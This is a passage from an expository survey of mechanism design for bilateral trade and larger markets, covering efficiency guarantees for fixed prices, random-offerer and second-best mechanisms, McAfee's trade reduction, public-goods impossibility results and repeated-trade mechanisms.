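Let A be the seller's average valuation and G the first-best gains from trade, so that first-best welfare is A + G. A mechanism that achieves a share β of the gains has welfare A + βG, which is at least β(A + G). Every guarantee for gains is therefore also a guarantee for welfare. The reverse is false, because a mechanism that never trades has welfare A but achieves none of the gains.

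The difference can be extreme. Suppose that for every t between 0 and L, the seller's cost is at most t with probability eᵗ⁻ᴸ, and the buyer's valuation is at least t with probability e⁻ᵗ. Costs are usually close to L and valuations close to 0, so worthwhile deals are rare. The first-best gains equal the integral of the product of these two probabilities from 0 to L, which is L·e⁻ᴸ.

At a fixed price p, the seller accepts with probability eᵖ⁻ᴸ, and the buyer's valuation exceeds p by less than e⁻ᵖ on average, counting the excess as zero when the valuation is below p. The buyer's expected gain is therefore less than e⁻ᴸ. The seller's expected gain is also less than e⁻ᴸ, so every fixed price achieves less than 2/L of the first-best gains, which is less than 10% when L = 20. However, welfare is more than 99.9999% of the first best even without any trade, because the seller's average valuation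 is 19.

The fixed price's share of the gains approaches zero as L grows. Blumrosen and Dobzinski had already proved in 2014 that fixed prices cannot guarantee any constant share.

### Letting one agent make the offer

Take-it-or-leave-it offers do much better in this example. A buyer with valuation v expects to gain (v − p)eᵖ⁻ᴸ from offering p, so its best offer is v − 1, and a seller with cost c does best to ask for c + 1. Whoever makes the offer, they trade when v exceeds c by at least 1, apart from a few cases at the ends of the range. As L grows, the gains from trade approach 2/e (about 74%) of the first best. This is also the second best for these priors.

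The expected gain from trade can depend heavily on who makes the offer. Suppose the seller's cost is just above zero and the buyer's valuation is at least u with probability 1/u, for every u from 1 up to a large maximum M. Every price in this range brings in the same expected revenue, so the seller asks for M to give up the slot as rarely as possible. The expected gain is then about 1, while the first best is 1 + ln M. If the buyer made the offer instead, the buyer would pay the seller's tiny cost and trade every time. Under mirror-image priors, the buyer's offer does badly and the seller's does well.

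Tossing a coin to decide who makes the offer protects against both problems. Deng, Mao, Sivan and Wang proved in 2022 that this random-offerer rule always achieves at least 1/8.23 of the first-best gains, the first constant guarantee for any mechanism. Fei raised the figure to 1/3.15 the same year. The best guarantee so far is 1/e, about 37%, from *The Power of Simple Mechanisms* (Bei, Wu and Zhou, 2026).

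In their proof, Bei and colleagues rank buyers from the highest valuation down and sellers from the lowest cost up, so that each pair is a point in a unit square. The pairs for whom trade is worthwhile form a region around the corner where both ranks are zero. The proof then draws a random number h between 0 and 1 and shrinks this region by a factor of eʰ along the buyers' axis and e¹⁻ʰ along the sellers' axis. The edge of the smaller region sets the price each seller asks and the price each buyer offers. If the seller makes the offer with probability 1 − h and the buyer with probability h, the proposer's expected profit is exactly 1/e of the first-best gains. Proposers who choose their own prices earn at least as much.

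This argument uses only the proposer's profit, but the other agent usually gains too. In the exponential example, each agent gets about 1/e of the first best. The true guarantee for two agents may therefore be higher than 1/e.

The worst-case share is below one half, as Babaioff, Dobzinski and Kupfer showed in 2021 with priors for which the random offerer achieves less than 49.5%. Others have since found worse cases, including one at 48.2% from an AI-guided evolutionary search and one at 46.0% in *Tighter Bounds for the Random-Offerer Mechanism in Bilateral Trade* (Jo, 2026). The lowest so far is 43.7%, in *An Improved Upper Bound for the Random-Offerer Mechanism in Bilateral Trade* (Shang and Chen, 2026). That paper combines a buyer much like the one above, which tempts the seller to ask for the maximum, with a seller distribution that tempts many buyers to offer too little. One such seller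 distribution can't bring the share below one half, but placing a scaled-down copy of the distribution at its own lower end, and repeating this many times, lowers the share to 43.7%.

### The second best always reaches one half

The best possible mechanism may lose less than the random offerer does. Before 2026, its worst-case share of the full gains from trade was known only to lie between 32% and 74%. In *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient*, Liu and colleagues proved that this share is exactly one half.

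The first step is to round costs up and valuations down, which reduces the problem to finite grids. A mechanism for the rounded valuations also works for the original ones, and its gains are at least as large, because rounding only understates what each deal is worth. With a fine enough grid, the first best barely changes.

The Lagrangian from the previous section is E{ q·[(v − c) + λw] }, where w is a deal's virtual surplus and λ is the multiplier on the budget constraint. Maximizing this expression over trading rules gives one value for each λ, and the second best is the smallest of these values. To show that the second best is at least half of the first-best gains, it is therefore enough to find, for every λ, a trading rule for which the expression is at least half of those gains. This rule doesn't have to satisfy the budget constraint, which makes it much easier to construct.

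Liu and colleagues look for a rule that, for a given seller prior, works with every buyer prior. The expression minus half the first best is a weighted average over the buyer's possible valuations, so the term for each valuation must be nonnegative. Each term depends only on how often buyers with that valuation or a lower one trade. A greedy procedure can therefore start with the lowest valuation and work upwards. At each valuation, it copies the trading probabilities from the one below, then raises them, starting with the cheapest sellers, until the term is nonnegative.

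In their example, λ is 1 and the seller's cost is 0, 1, 2 or 3, with probabilities 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. The procedure gives these probabilities of trade:

| Buyer's valuation | Seller's cost 0 | Seller's cost 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.97 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.34 |

When the buyer's valuation is 1, only trade with the seller whose cost is 0 creates a surplus. This surplus enters the Lagrangian twice, once as a gain from trade and once weighted by the multiplier λ = 1, so trading a quarter of the time is enough to reach one half. At a valuation of 2, the same probability is too low because the first-best gains are larger and trade with the lower-valuation buyer creates a rent that the higher-valuation buyer must receive.

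These accumulating rents are the main difficulty because the procedure might run out of sellers whose trades still help. To rule this out, Liu and colleagues suppose that the procedure fails for some sequence of seller types and take the shortest such sequence. They show that removing one type leaves a shorter sequence for which it also fails, which is a contradiction. The argument works for a target of one half because a ratio in the calculation stays below 2 for every λ, though it approaches 2 as λ grows.

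The same construction supports higher targets for smaller λ. Jo used λ = 1, where the target is 2/π and the Lagrangian is at most the sum of what a seller and a buyer would each expect to earn by making the offer. The random offerer therefore achieves at least 1/π of the first best, the best known guarantee until Bei and colleagues reached 1/e.

### Priors that lose half the gains

Liu and colleagues also construct priors for which the second best is barely more than half. The seller's cost is exactly 0 with a small probability P, and the buyer's valuation is exactly 1 with the same probability. All other sellers and buyers are "ordinary", with costs usually near 1 and valuations usually near 0. In one version, an ordinary buyer with valuation v has a virtual value of about −v/10, and ordinary sellers are symmetric.

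A trade between a zero-cost seller and a buyer with valuation 1 creates no rents, because no type is more eager to trade than either of them. Its whole surplus can therefore subsidize other trades. When an ordinary buyer trades with a zero-cost seller, the rents exceed the surplus by 10%, so the trade requires a subsidy of 0.1 per unit of surplus.

Let the expected gains from the rent-free deal be 1 unit. When P is very small, the other deals with zero-cost sellers are worth 10 units, as are the other deals with top buyers. Deals between two ordinary agents add only 0.7 units and need more money than they are worth. The first best is therefore 21.7 units. Money from the rent-free deal can fund 10 of the 20 units in the two 10-unit groups, so the second best is 11 units, or 51% of the first best. Replacing 10 with larger numbers brings this share as close to one half as we like.

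The example is sensitive to small changes. If every ordinary buyer instead has the same slightly negative virtual value, and sellers again mirror this, the second best approaches 100% of the first best as that value approaches zero. Milder assumptions about the priors also improve the guarantee. *From Bilateral Trade to Matching Markets* (2026) shows that if the buyer's hazard rate never decreases, the exact guarantee is about 72.5% for any seller prior.

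Even a small subsidy improves the worst-case guarantee. According to *Second-Best Gains from Trade in Matching Markets*, a subsidy of 1% of the first-best gains raises the guarantee from one-half to at least 56.6%, and a subsidy of 10% raises it to about 73.5%. The paper also proves the one-half guarantee by shrinking regions of ranks. To guarantee full efficiency for all priors, however, the subsidy must equal the entire first-best gains, as it does for the slot.

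### Guarantees for social welfare

Some fixed price always achieves at least half of the first-best welfare. One such price is the seller's median valuation m. Let H be the seller's average valuation when it is above m. If the buyer's valuation v is above m, welfare is v/2 + H/2, while the first best is at most v + H/2. If v is below m, there is no trade, so welfare is at least H/2, while the first best is at most m/2 + H/2, which is no more than H.

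The exact welfare guarantee for the best fixed price is about 73.8%. Lin, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *The Exact Welfare Guarantee of Fixed-Price Bilateral Trade*, and Jiang, Gao and Cai found this figure independently. In the hardest cases, the buyer's valuation is almost always moderate but has a tiny chance of being enormous, and the seller's cost varies over the moderate range. A low price excludes many sellers who should sell to the rare buyer with an enormous valuation, while a high price excludes the usual buyer.

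Lin and colleagues also calculated how the guarantee for gains depends on the ratio of first-best gains (G) to the seller's average valuation (A). If the two are equal, the best fixed price secures at least 54% of the gains. The guarantee falls to 36% if G is a tenth of A and to 26% if it is a hundredth. Fixed prices therefore secure a small share of the gains mainly when those gains are small relative to the seller's average valuation.

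To beat 73.8%, a mechanism has to give up some of the fixed price's robustness. *Welfare Maximization in Bilateral Trade* analyzes a mechanism in which the buyer makes an offer at or above a reserve price. Without a reserve, the buyer's offer guarantees only 1 − 1/e of first-best welfare, about 63%, because some buyers offer too little. A well-chosen reserve raises this to at least 74.6%. The seller's dominant strategy is still to accept any offer above its cost, but the buyer must know the seller's prior. In less extreme cases, a reserve may not help. For the slot, for example, every reserve up to 0.5 leaves the expected gains at 1/8.

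The second best guarantees about 88.8% of first-best welfare, a figure that Liu, Qin and Wang (2026) proved exact in *Sharp Second-Best Welfare in Bilateral and Matching Markets*. The guarantee rises to 91.1% if the buyer's hazard rate never decreases. The worst priors for welfare differ from the worst priors for gains from trade. In the example where half the gains are lost, the seller usually keeps an item worth almost 1, so the lost trades barely affect welfare.

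### When burning money helps

A mechanism burns money if it charges the buyer more than it pays the seller and neither agent gets the difference. Burning money never helps in a Bayesian mechanism. The designer can instead return the average surplus as a fixed payment, which doesn't affect anyone's report, and then rearrange the payments so that they balance for every pair of valuations.

This method fails when honesty must be a dominant strategy and the mechanism may never run a deficit. The surplus can be large for some pairs of reports and zero for others, and a fixed payment would cause a deficit whenever it is zero. Babaioff, Nisan and Shaulker (2026), in *The Power and Limits of Money Burning in Bilateral Trade*, asked whether burning money can be worthwhile under these conditions.

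No single price allows trade both between a seller with cost 0.05 and a buyer with valuation 0.45, and between a seller with cost 0.55 and a buyer with valuation 0.95. We already know that a rule without lotteries can't beat the best fixed price, even if it may keep money. To allow both trades, such a rule would also have to let the 0.05 seller trade with the 0.95 buyer. That buyer could claim a valuation of 0.45 and so would pay at most 0.45, while the seller could claim a cost of 0.55 and so would receive at least 0.55, leaving a deficit of at least 0.1.

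A randomized rule can avoid the loss by completing each of the two smaller deals only 90% of the time. Costs count as low up to 0.05 and as high from there up to 0.55. Valuations count as high if they are at least 0.95 and as low if they are at least 0.45 but below 0.95. There is no trade for any remaining pair, including a high cost with a low valuation. The payments below are averages over the lottery.

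| Cost | Valuation | Chance of trade | Buyer pays | Seller receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | 90% | 0.405 | 0.045 |
| High | High | 90% | 0.855 | 0.495 |
| Low | High | 100% | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In the last row, we can split the chance of trade into two parts. For the first 90%, the buyer pays at a rate of 0.45 and the seller receives at a rate of 0.55, which creates a deficit of 0.09. For the final 10%, the buyer pays at a rate of 0.95 and the seller receives at a rate of 0.05, which creates a surplus of 0.09 that covers the deficit. If the smaller deals always went through, there would be no final part to provide this surplus.

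Under a lottery over fixed prices, the probabilities of the two smaller deals add up to at most 100%, whereas here they add up to 180%. But the mechanism burns 0.36 on each of these deals, the entire expected gain for agents exactly at the cutoffs. To benefit the agents, Babaioff and colleagues use many more cutoffs. Deals that span two steps of the resulting grid then go through more than half the time, and the agents keep more than half of the possible gain. A fixed price allows at most three of these overlapping deals, however many there are. For suitable priors, burning money can therefore make both agents better off than any fixed price does, by an arbitrarily large factor. Schwartz and Wen's earlier example of such an advantage relied on correlated valuations.

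Even so, these mechanisms do not guarantee any constant share of the first-best gains. Babaioff and colleagues construct priors for which almost all the gains come from many small deals spread across the range of valuations. To complete a substantial share of these deals without a deficit, a mechanism must complete somewhat larger deals more often, and even larger ones more often still. After enough steps, the required probability exceeds 1. Burning money can raise welfare by at most 35.5% over the best fixed price, because fixed prices already guarantee 73.8% of first-best welfare. The exact maximum improvement is unknown.

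The table lists the shares of the first best that each type of rule guarantees. These guarantees hold for all independent priors unless the table gives a further condition.

| Target | When honesty must be best | Rule | Guaranteed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gains | Always, for both agents | Fixed price | No constant share |
| Gains | Always, for both agents | Any rule that may burn money | No constant share |
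| Gains | On average | Random offerer | At least 36.8%; the exact figure is at most 43.7% |
| Gains | On average | Second best | 50% |
| Gains, if the buyer's hazard rate never decreases | On average | Second best | 72.5% |
| Welfare | Always, for both agents | Fixed price | 73.8% |
| Welfare | Always for the seller, on average for the buyer | Buyer's offer with a reserve price | At least 74.6% |
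| Welfare | On average | Second best | 88.8% |
| Welfare, if the buyer's hazard rate never decreases | On average | Second best | 91.1% |

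## Many agents: markets improve, shared benefits get worse

A buyer and a seller lose worthwhile deals because each can move the price by misreporting. In a large market, one trader's report barely moves the price, so traders gain little by lying and the market loses little value. When a group makes a single decision that affects everyone, one agent's report barely moves the decision either, but this makes the problem worse because an agent who can't affect the decision has no reason to help pay for it.

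### Giving up one trade

Suppose four agents each want a processor slot and four others each own one. We rank the buyers from highest to lowest valuation and the sellers from lowest to highest cost.

| Pair | Buyer's valuation | Seller's cost | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Second | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Third | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Fourth | 0.2 | 0.7 | None |

The first three pairs should trade, for a total surplus of 1.4. McAfee's *A dominant strategy double auction* (1992) gives a rule that never runs a deficit, makes honesty a dominant strategy, and loses at most the least valuable of these trades.

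The rule averages the two reports of the first pair that should not trade, here the fourth, to get a price of 0.45. If the third buyer and the third seller both accept this price, the first three pairs trade at it. But the third seller would lose 0.05, so the rule cancels the third trade and uses that pair's reports as the prices. The first two buyers each pay 0.6, and the first two sellers each receive 0.5. The surplus is 1.3, or 93% of the first best. If the fourth buyer's valuation were 0.4 instead, the price would be 0.55 and all three trades would take place.

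No agent can gain by lying, because its report can change whether it trades but can't get it a better price. The second buyer pays 0.6 if it bids anything above that, and if it bids less, it falls to third place and doesn't trade. The third buyer can get a slot only by bidding above 0.8, and it would then pay 0.8, more than the slot is worth to it. The third seller can trade by asking for 0.45 or less, but it would receive 0.45 for a slot worth 0.5 to it.

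When k trades are efficient, the rule makes at least the k − 1 most valuable ones, so it achieves at least 1 − 1/k of the gains, as *Robustness in Mechanism Design* notes. For a single pair, k = 1 and this lower bound is zero.

The traders don't necessarily receive these gains. In the example, whoever runs the market keeps 0.2. Segal-Halevi, Hassidim and Aumann (2016) point out in *SBBA* that the operator can keep almost the entire surplus. Suppose the first three buyers all have valuations of 0.9 and the first three sellers all have costs of 0.1, while the fourth buyer reports 0 and the fourth seller reports 0.15. The third seller would refuse a price of 0.075, the average of the fourth pair's reports, so two buyers pay 0.9 each, two sellers receive 0.1 each, and no trader gains anything. Segal-Halevi and colleagues propose a rule under which the sellers receive everything the buyers pay.

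### How quickly the losses disappear

With n buyers and n sellers whose valuations are all uniform on [0,1], the first-best gains average n²/(4n + 2), which is 1/6 for one pair and about 25 for a hundred pairs. With a hundred pairs, the least valuable efficient trade is worth about 0.015 on average, so trade reduction loses at most 0.06% of the gains. A fixed price of 0.5 loses about 5%, because the number of willing buyers rarely equals the number of willing sellers. The subsidy needed for full efficiency is exactly 1/n of the gains, so it falls from all of the gains for one pair to 1% for a hundred.

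Most real markets don't use trade reduction. Rustichini, Satterthwaite and Williams (1994), in *Convergence to Efficiency in a Simple Market with Incomplete Information*, studied an auction that sets one price where reported supply meets reported demand. With one buyer and one seller, splitting the difference between their offers is one such auction. They found that with m traders on each side, traders in equilibrium misreport by an amount at most of order 1/m, and the resulting inefficiency is at most of order 1/m². Doubling the number of traders therefore cuts the bound on the loss to about a quarter.

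The loss shrinks faster than the misreporting because small misreports prevent only trades with a small surplus. If traders misreport by about 1/m, only a few trades are lost, each worth about 1/m, while the total gains grow in proportion to m.

Gresik and Satterthwaite (1989) had earlier shown in *The Rate at Which a Simple Market Converges to Efficiency as the Number of Traders Increases* that the best possible mechanism loses at most a share of order (ln m)/m². The 1994 result removed the logarithm from this bound, because the best mechanism can't lose more than the auction does.

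Some markets work well even when the traders don't play an equilibrium. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (Aldridge, 2026) describes a 1993 experiment by Gode and Sunder in which simulated traders made random offers. When a budget constraint kept them from trading at a loss, their market was almost as efficient as one with human traders.

### Markets with few substitutes

More traders help only if they can replace one another. If a thousand buyers can each use only a different seller's slot, the market consists of a thousand separate two-party problems, so no guarantee that covers every matching market can be better than the guarantee for two parties.

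*Second-Best Gains from Trade in Matching Markets* proves that the second best achieves at least half of the first-best gains in every matching market with independent valuations, the same bound as for one pair. The bound also holds with additional restrictions, such as a cap on the number of trades, as long as cancelling some trades never makes the rest impermissible.

The difficulty in the proof is that a buyer's report affects both whether the buyer trades and with whom. The proof therefore fixes all reports except those of one buyer and one seller and considers when the efficient matching pairs them. If it pairs them at one valuation and cost, it also pairs them when the buyer's valuation is higher or the seller's cost is lower. These cases form a region like the one in the two-party problem, and the proof shrinks it in a similar way. Every remaining deal belongs to the efficient matching,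 so the deals can't conflict.

*From Bilateral Trade to Matching Markets* gives a more general reason. Any guarantee that the second best satisfies for all two-party priors extends unchanged to matching markets. The 72.5% guarantee for buyers whose hazard rates never decrease also carries over. If each buyer has only two possible valuations, the exact guarantee is 8/9 when each seller has at most two possible valuations, 27/32 when each has at most three, and close to 4/5 when each has many.

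In the matching-market version of the random offerer, a coin toss decides whether the rule maximizes the sellers' profit or the buyers'. Bei and colleagues show that its exact guarantee is 1/e, or about 37%, of the first best. The two-party guarantee may be higher, so competition between trades could lower the guarantee. In the worst case, the market can have either many uncertain trades or one certain trade, but not both. The uncertain trades have larger total gains, but much of that would go to the other side as information rent. The profit-maximizing rules therefore choose the certain trade, which is worth only slightly more than 1/e of the first best.

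### One decision for everyone

Now suppose n agents share a network and must decide whether to upgrade it. The upgrade costs 0.3 per agent and benefits all of them. Their private valuations of it are independent and uniform on [0,1]. As n grows, the average valuation tends to 0.5, so the upgrade is almost certainly efficient and creates a surplus of about 0.2 per agent.

Let Q(v) be the probability of an upgrade when one agent reports v and the others are honest. If an agent with a valuation of zero is to take part, the rent formula implies that an agent with valuation v pays, on average, at most

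vQ(v) − ∫ Q(t) dt, with t running from 0 to v.

In a large group, one report hardly affects the decision, so Q is nearly constant. If Q is 0.9 for every report, the formula gives a payment of 0.9v − 0.9v = 0. Any agent could claim the upgrade is worth nothing to it, pay nothing, and benefit just as often.

We can use virtual values to bound how much money the group can raise. An agent's virtual value is 2v − 1, as for the buyer of a slot. Let W be the group's average virtual value, and let q now be the probability of an upgrade given all the reports. Expected contributions per agent are at most E{ q·W }. W has mean zero and standard deviation 1/√(3n). The group would raise the most by upgrading only when W is positive, but even then it could collect at most half a standard deviation, or about 0.29/√n per agent. With 100 agents, this is 0.029.

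The contributions must cover 0.3 times the probability of an upgrade, so this probability can't be much more than 1/√n. It falls much faster than that as n grows, because W must average at least 0.3 across the cases in which the group upgrades. The average valuation in those cases must therefore be at least 0.65, and an average that high is very unlikely in a large group.

The table gives the probability of an upgrade under the second-best mechanism. In the last column, the total cost stays at 3 however many agents there are. The figures for 100 or more agents are approximate.

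| Agents | Upgrade is efficient, at 0.3 per agent | Group upgrades, at 0.3 per agent | Group upgrades, at a total cost of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 98.7% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| 100 | Almost 100% | Less than 0.0001% | 68% |
| 1,000 | Almost 100% | Practically 0% | 92% |
| 10,000 | Almost 100% | Practically 0% | 98% |

Larger groups do worse only if the cost grows quickly enough with the number of agents, n. Total voluntary contributions can grow in proportion to √n, so they eventually cover any fixed cost but fall ever further behind a cost proportional to n. *Strength in Numbers* (2021) analyzes this type of problem with a cost that can grow with n.

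### The general theorems

Mailath and Postlewaite (1990), in *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, considered a yes-or-no decision that needs everyone's agreement. They proved that, under mild conditions and with independent valuations, the probability of an efficient "yes" goes to zero as the number of agents grows. They also gave an example in which this happens even though everyone knows that "yes" is efficient.

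Rob (1989), in *Pollution claim settlements under private information*, analyzed a plant that must compensate the residents it harms. As Neeman explains, Mailath and Postlewaite's result applies when residents must pay the plant to stop, and Rob's applies when the plant must pay them. In both cases, as the group grows, one resident's lie about the harm becomes less likely to change the outcome, but the money the resident gains by lying stays the same.

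The network example also applies to Rob's problem. Suppose the harm to each resident is uniform on [0,1] and the plant earns 0.7 per resident. Operating is efficient because the average harm is 0.5. But in a large town, the plant would have to pay every resident almost 1, because even the worst-affected resident must agree and anyone can claim to be that resident. The surplus per resident, 0.7 minus the harm, has the same distribution as a valuation minus 0.3, so the probability that the plant operates is the same as in the third column.

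The failure doesn't require everyone to know the distribution of valuations. *Lexicographic Robustness and the Efficiency of Optimal Mechanisms* (Kambhampati, 2026) studies a profit-maximizing provider that guards against the worst cases instead of relying on a prior. Each agent's valuation is either high or low. When there are many agents and the cost per agent is fixed, the provider is likely to build only if nearly all agents have high valuations.

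*The Scope of Anonymous Voluntary Bargaining Under Asymmetric Information* (Lehrer and Neeman, 2000) allows more general preferences and valuations that are correlated among neighbours. It requires the rules to ignore agents' identities and to give similar results in all sufficiently large groups. Both the decision and the payments then become independent of the agents' preferences as the group grows. A change that would hurt some agents either doesn't happen or has to be forced on them.

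Lehrer and Neeman cite oil fields as evidence. Unitizing a field, which means its owners run it as a single unit, was generally agreed to be efficient. But in 1975, more than a century after the first American oil discovery, as many as 60% of the fields in Oklahoma and 80% of those in Texas were still not fully unitized. This fits the theorem but doesn't show how much of the delay came from private information rather than ordinary haggling over shares.

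### Compulsion, subsidies and exclusion

A compulsory charge of 0.3 per agent pays for the network upgrade and secures nearly all the gains if the group is large. The authority only needs to know that the average valuation is about 0.5. But 30% of the agents value the upgrade at less than 0.3, so the charge leaves them worse off. The authority can't exempt them, because the other agents would also claim to value the upgrade at less than 0.3.

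Agents who don't yet know their valuations would voluntarily accept the same charge, since each expects a benefit of 0.5. They would also accept it after learning their valuations if everyone knew that no valuation was below 0.3. In a large group, knowing that the total benefit exceeds the total cost isn't enough to ensure that everyone accepts the charge voluntarily.

If the group upgrades whenever this is efficient, voluntary contributions tend to zero as the group grows, and an outside subsidy must cover almost the entire cost. The outsider then pays 0.3 per agent to create a surplus of 0.2. In a large market for slots, the necessary subsidy is only a tiny fraction of the gains.

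If agents who don't pay are excluded, each agent's decision affects its own access. With an access fee f, a share 1 − f of the agents join, so the revenue per agent is f(1 − f), which is at most 0.25. Exclusion therefore can't finance the upgrade at a cost of 0.3 per agent. If the cost is 0.2, a fee of about 0.28 covers it, and the group gets 87% of the first-best gains. The rest is lost because 28% of the agents stay out, although letting them in would cost nothing.

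These results also rely on valuations being independent. Pesendorfer (1998), in *Pollution Claim Settlements under Correlated Information*, found that large groups can decide efficiently if valuations are correlated. A later section covers this case.

### Which dilemmas behave like markets

What happens when one agent refuses to take part helps show which case applies. If several agents can supply the same slot, bandwidth or delivery, a buyer refused by one can go to another. Each deal affects only the agents who make it, and adding agents brings the outcome closer to the first best.

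Dilemmas over a common resource behave more like the network upgrade. If each agent must hold back to keep a fishery productive or a channel uncongested, everyone benefits from the restraint, including agents who contribute nothing. In a large group, one agent's refusal to pay barely changes how much restraint the group can buy, so each agent has a reason to let the others pay.

Some problems that look like markets get harder to solve as more people are involved. Suppose a job needs a hundred slots at the same time, each from a different owner, and there are no spare slots. Every owner can then block the job, as every resident can block Rob's plant, so agreement becomes less likely as the job requires more owners. If there were thousands of interchangeable slots, the buyer could replace any owner who held out.

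A group can also turn part of a shared problem into a market. If it limits the total catch from a fishery and divides the limit into tradable quotas, many small holders can trade them almost efficiently. But the group must still choose one limit for everyone, and voluntary payments alone are unlikely to lead to an efficient choice.

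## Repeated dealings and learned prices

In the results so far, each buyer meets each seller only once. If the same two agents decide every day who gets the slot, an agent that walks away also gives up its future gains, so it may accept an expected loss today. When there are many slots, a mechanism can also limit how often an agent claims a given valuation. A platform whose traders are new every day can't use either method, but it can learn a good price from what earlier traders accepted.

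### Trading the slot every day

Suppose both agents draw new valuations every day, independently and uniformly from [0,1]. They use VCG, and a bank covers the deficit, which averages 1/6 a day. To recover this money, the bank charges each agent a daily fee of 1/12.

VCG gives each agent 1/6 a day on average, or 1/12 after the fee. A buyer whose valuation is 0 today gains nothing today but still owes the fee. The buyer's future gains are worth (1/12) × δ/(1 − δ), where δ is the discount factor, the value today of receiving 1 tomorrow. These gains cover today's fee of 1/12 if δ is at least 1/2. The agents don't know tomorrow's valuations yet, so they are partly in the position of agents who sign a contract before learning their valuations.

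Athey and Miller (2007), in *Efficiency in repeated trade with hidden valuations*, proved that the threshold of 1/2 also holds for other distributions if both agents' valuations cover the same range. But the bank's balance follows a random walk, so it eventually exceeds any limit.

If payments must balance exactly every day and honesty must remain a dominant strategy, trade is inefficient however patient the agents are. Promises of future gains can replace money as a reward, but they must satisfy the same balance condition as VCG payments. In the uniform case, the best the agents can do is trade at a fixed price of 0.5 every day, which yields 75% of the first best.

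A bank account with a limited balance works much better. The agents trade efficiently while the balance is in its middle range. When it is low, they trade inefficiently in a way that rebuilds it, and when it is high, they skip trade and withdraw money. In the uniform case, this yields 90.1% of the first-best gains at δ = 0.67 and 98.9% at δ = 0.95. The scheme requires that the agents not collude against the bank, since together they could keep the account permanently at its lowest level.

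### Balancing the budget over time

Athey and Segal (2013), in *An Efficient Dynamic Mechanism*, balance the budget without a bank by requiring only that honesty be each agent's best choice on average. When an agent's report changes what the other agent can expect to gain, the reporting agent receives or pays the amount of that change.

On a single day, this is the expected-externality mechanism with a different fixed payment. A buyer who reports v pays the seller v²/2 − 1/6. If the buyer is honest, this payment averages zero whatever the seller does, so it doesn't affect the seller's incentives. If a high valuation today makes a high valuation tomorrow more likely, the buyer's payment also includes the effect of today's report on the seller's expected costs on later days.

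Patient agents will stay in this mechanism voluntarily if there are finitely many possible valuations, the dealings never end, and today's valuations eventually stop affecting later ones.

### When private information lasts

Skrzypacz and Toikka (2015), in *Mechanisms for Repeated Trade*, extended Krishna and Perry's test to repeated trade and found the exact condition for efficiency. Repeating the VCG mechanism creates a total deficit equal to the total expected gains from trade. Entry fees can offset this deficit, but the mechanism cannot charge an agent more than its most pessimistic type expects to gain. Efficient trade is therefore possible only if the total gains expected by the most pessimistic buyer and those expected by the most pessimistic seller add up to at least that deficit.

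With new valuations every day, the most pessimistic agent loses only the first day's gains. It expects δ times the average, which again gives a threshold of 1/2. Now suppose the buyer's valuation changes each day with probability ρ₁, the seller's changes with probability ρ₂, and both otherwise stay the same. If both valuations have the same range, efficiency requires

√(ρ₁ρ₂) ≥ (1 − δ)/δ.

δ must be at least 0.91 if both probabilities are 10%, and at least 0.99 if both are 1%. If either agent's valuation never changes, no δ below 1 is high enough. If neither valuation ever changes, the problem is the same as in a single meeting.

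Agents who meet more often discount less between meetings, but their valuations also change less, so meeting more often is not the same as being more patient. As meetings become very frequent, efficiency requires the geometric average of the rates at which the two valuations change to be at least the discount rate. At a discount rate of 5% a year, workloads that change every week easily meet this condition, but costs and valuations that change once in thirty years do not.

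Private knowledge about future valuations also matters. In one of Skrzypacz and Toikka's examples, valuations change every day, but each agent privately knows whether its own tend to be high or low. The most pessimistic buyer's valuations have density 2(1 − v), so it expects gains of only 1/12 on a typical day, half the average. The most pessimistic seller expects the same. Both expect no gains on the first day, so their expectations always add up to slightly too little, however patient they are. If the densities can be at most half as steep, a δ of 2/3 is enough.

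The result is even more negative when valuations are normally distributed and drift back towards a mean. The subsidy then equals the entire first-best gains for any δ, because an agent can start with a valuation so unfavorable that it takes arbitrarily long to recover. However, the second-best mechanism blocks fewer deals over time, as the initial valuations lose their influence.

Agents can still need outside help when the exact condition is met. The condition guarantees either that the budget balances every day or that the agents are willing to stay every day, but not both. If the last day is known in advance, the two can't be achieved together, because the last day is a one-shot problem. The agents then need a bank to carry the imbalances or a court to enforce the contract.

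### Rationing claims

In *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions*, Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007) have each agent report its valuations for K separate problems at once and require those reports to match the frequencies in the prior. This quota prevents agents from claiming a convenient valuation too often.

In an earlier example, the seller's cost was 0 or 11 and the buyer's valuation was 1 or 12, with equal probabilities. Suppose the agents trade at a price halfway between their reports, unless the seller reports 11 and the buyer reports 1. In a single deal with an honest seller, a buyer with valuation 12 expects to gain 3.25 by reporting honestly and 5.75 by claiming a valuation of 1.

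Now suppose the agents decide on K slots together, and each must report its higher valuation for exactly half of them. The buyer can then understate its valuation of one slot only by overstating its valuation of another. If it swaps its reports for a slot worth 12 and a slot worth 1, its expected total payment stays the same. But it always gets the slot worth 1 and gets the slot worth 12 only half the time, which lowers the expected value of the slots it gets by 11 × 1/2 = 5.5.

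The quota still forces some lies. If six of ten slots are worth 12 to the buyer, it has to claim that one of those six is worth 1. The table assumes that agents lie only when they have to.

| Slots | Share of each agent's reports that are false | Share of first-best gains |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 18.8% | 71% |
| 100 | 4.0% | 94% |
| 1,000 | 1.3% | 98% |
| 10,000 | 0.4% | 99% |

The best mechanism we found for a single deal in this example also achieves 94%. The quota does better only with more than about 120 slots.

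Jackson and Sonnenschein show that, for any finite set of valuations, the agents' payoffs approach the target in every equilibrium, and the share of forced lies is of order 1/√K. *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007)* (Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel, 2022) loosens a bound in the definition of approximate honesty, and the theorem still holds. For bargaining, *A note on linked bargaining* refines the quota so that losses shrink exponentially rather than polynomially.

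The agents may withdraw after seeing the results, but only from all the deals at once. If they could reject individual deals, they could lie selectively and then refuse the ones that turned out badly. Someone must therefore enforce the rules. If the deals take place one after another, the agents must also be patient, or they will care mainly about the first few.

The quota also has to match how often each value actually occurs. If the buyer values 70% of the slots at 12, a quota of half forces it to lie about a fifth of the slots, however many slots there are. Private information that persists across slots causes problems here too. A seller whose cost is 11 for every slot would have to claim a cost of 0 for half of them, so it would probably withdraw.

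### Learning a price from strangers

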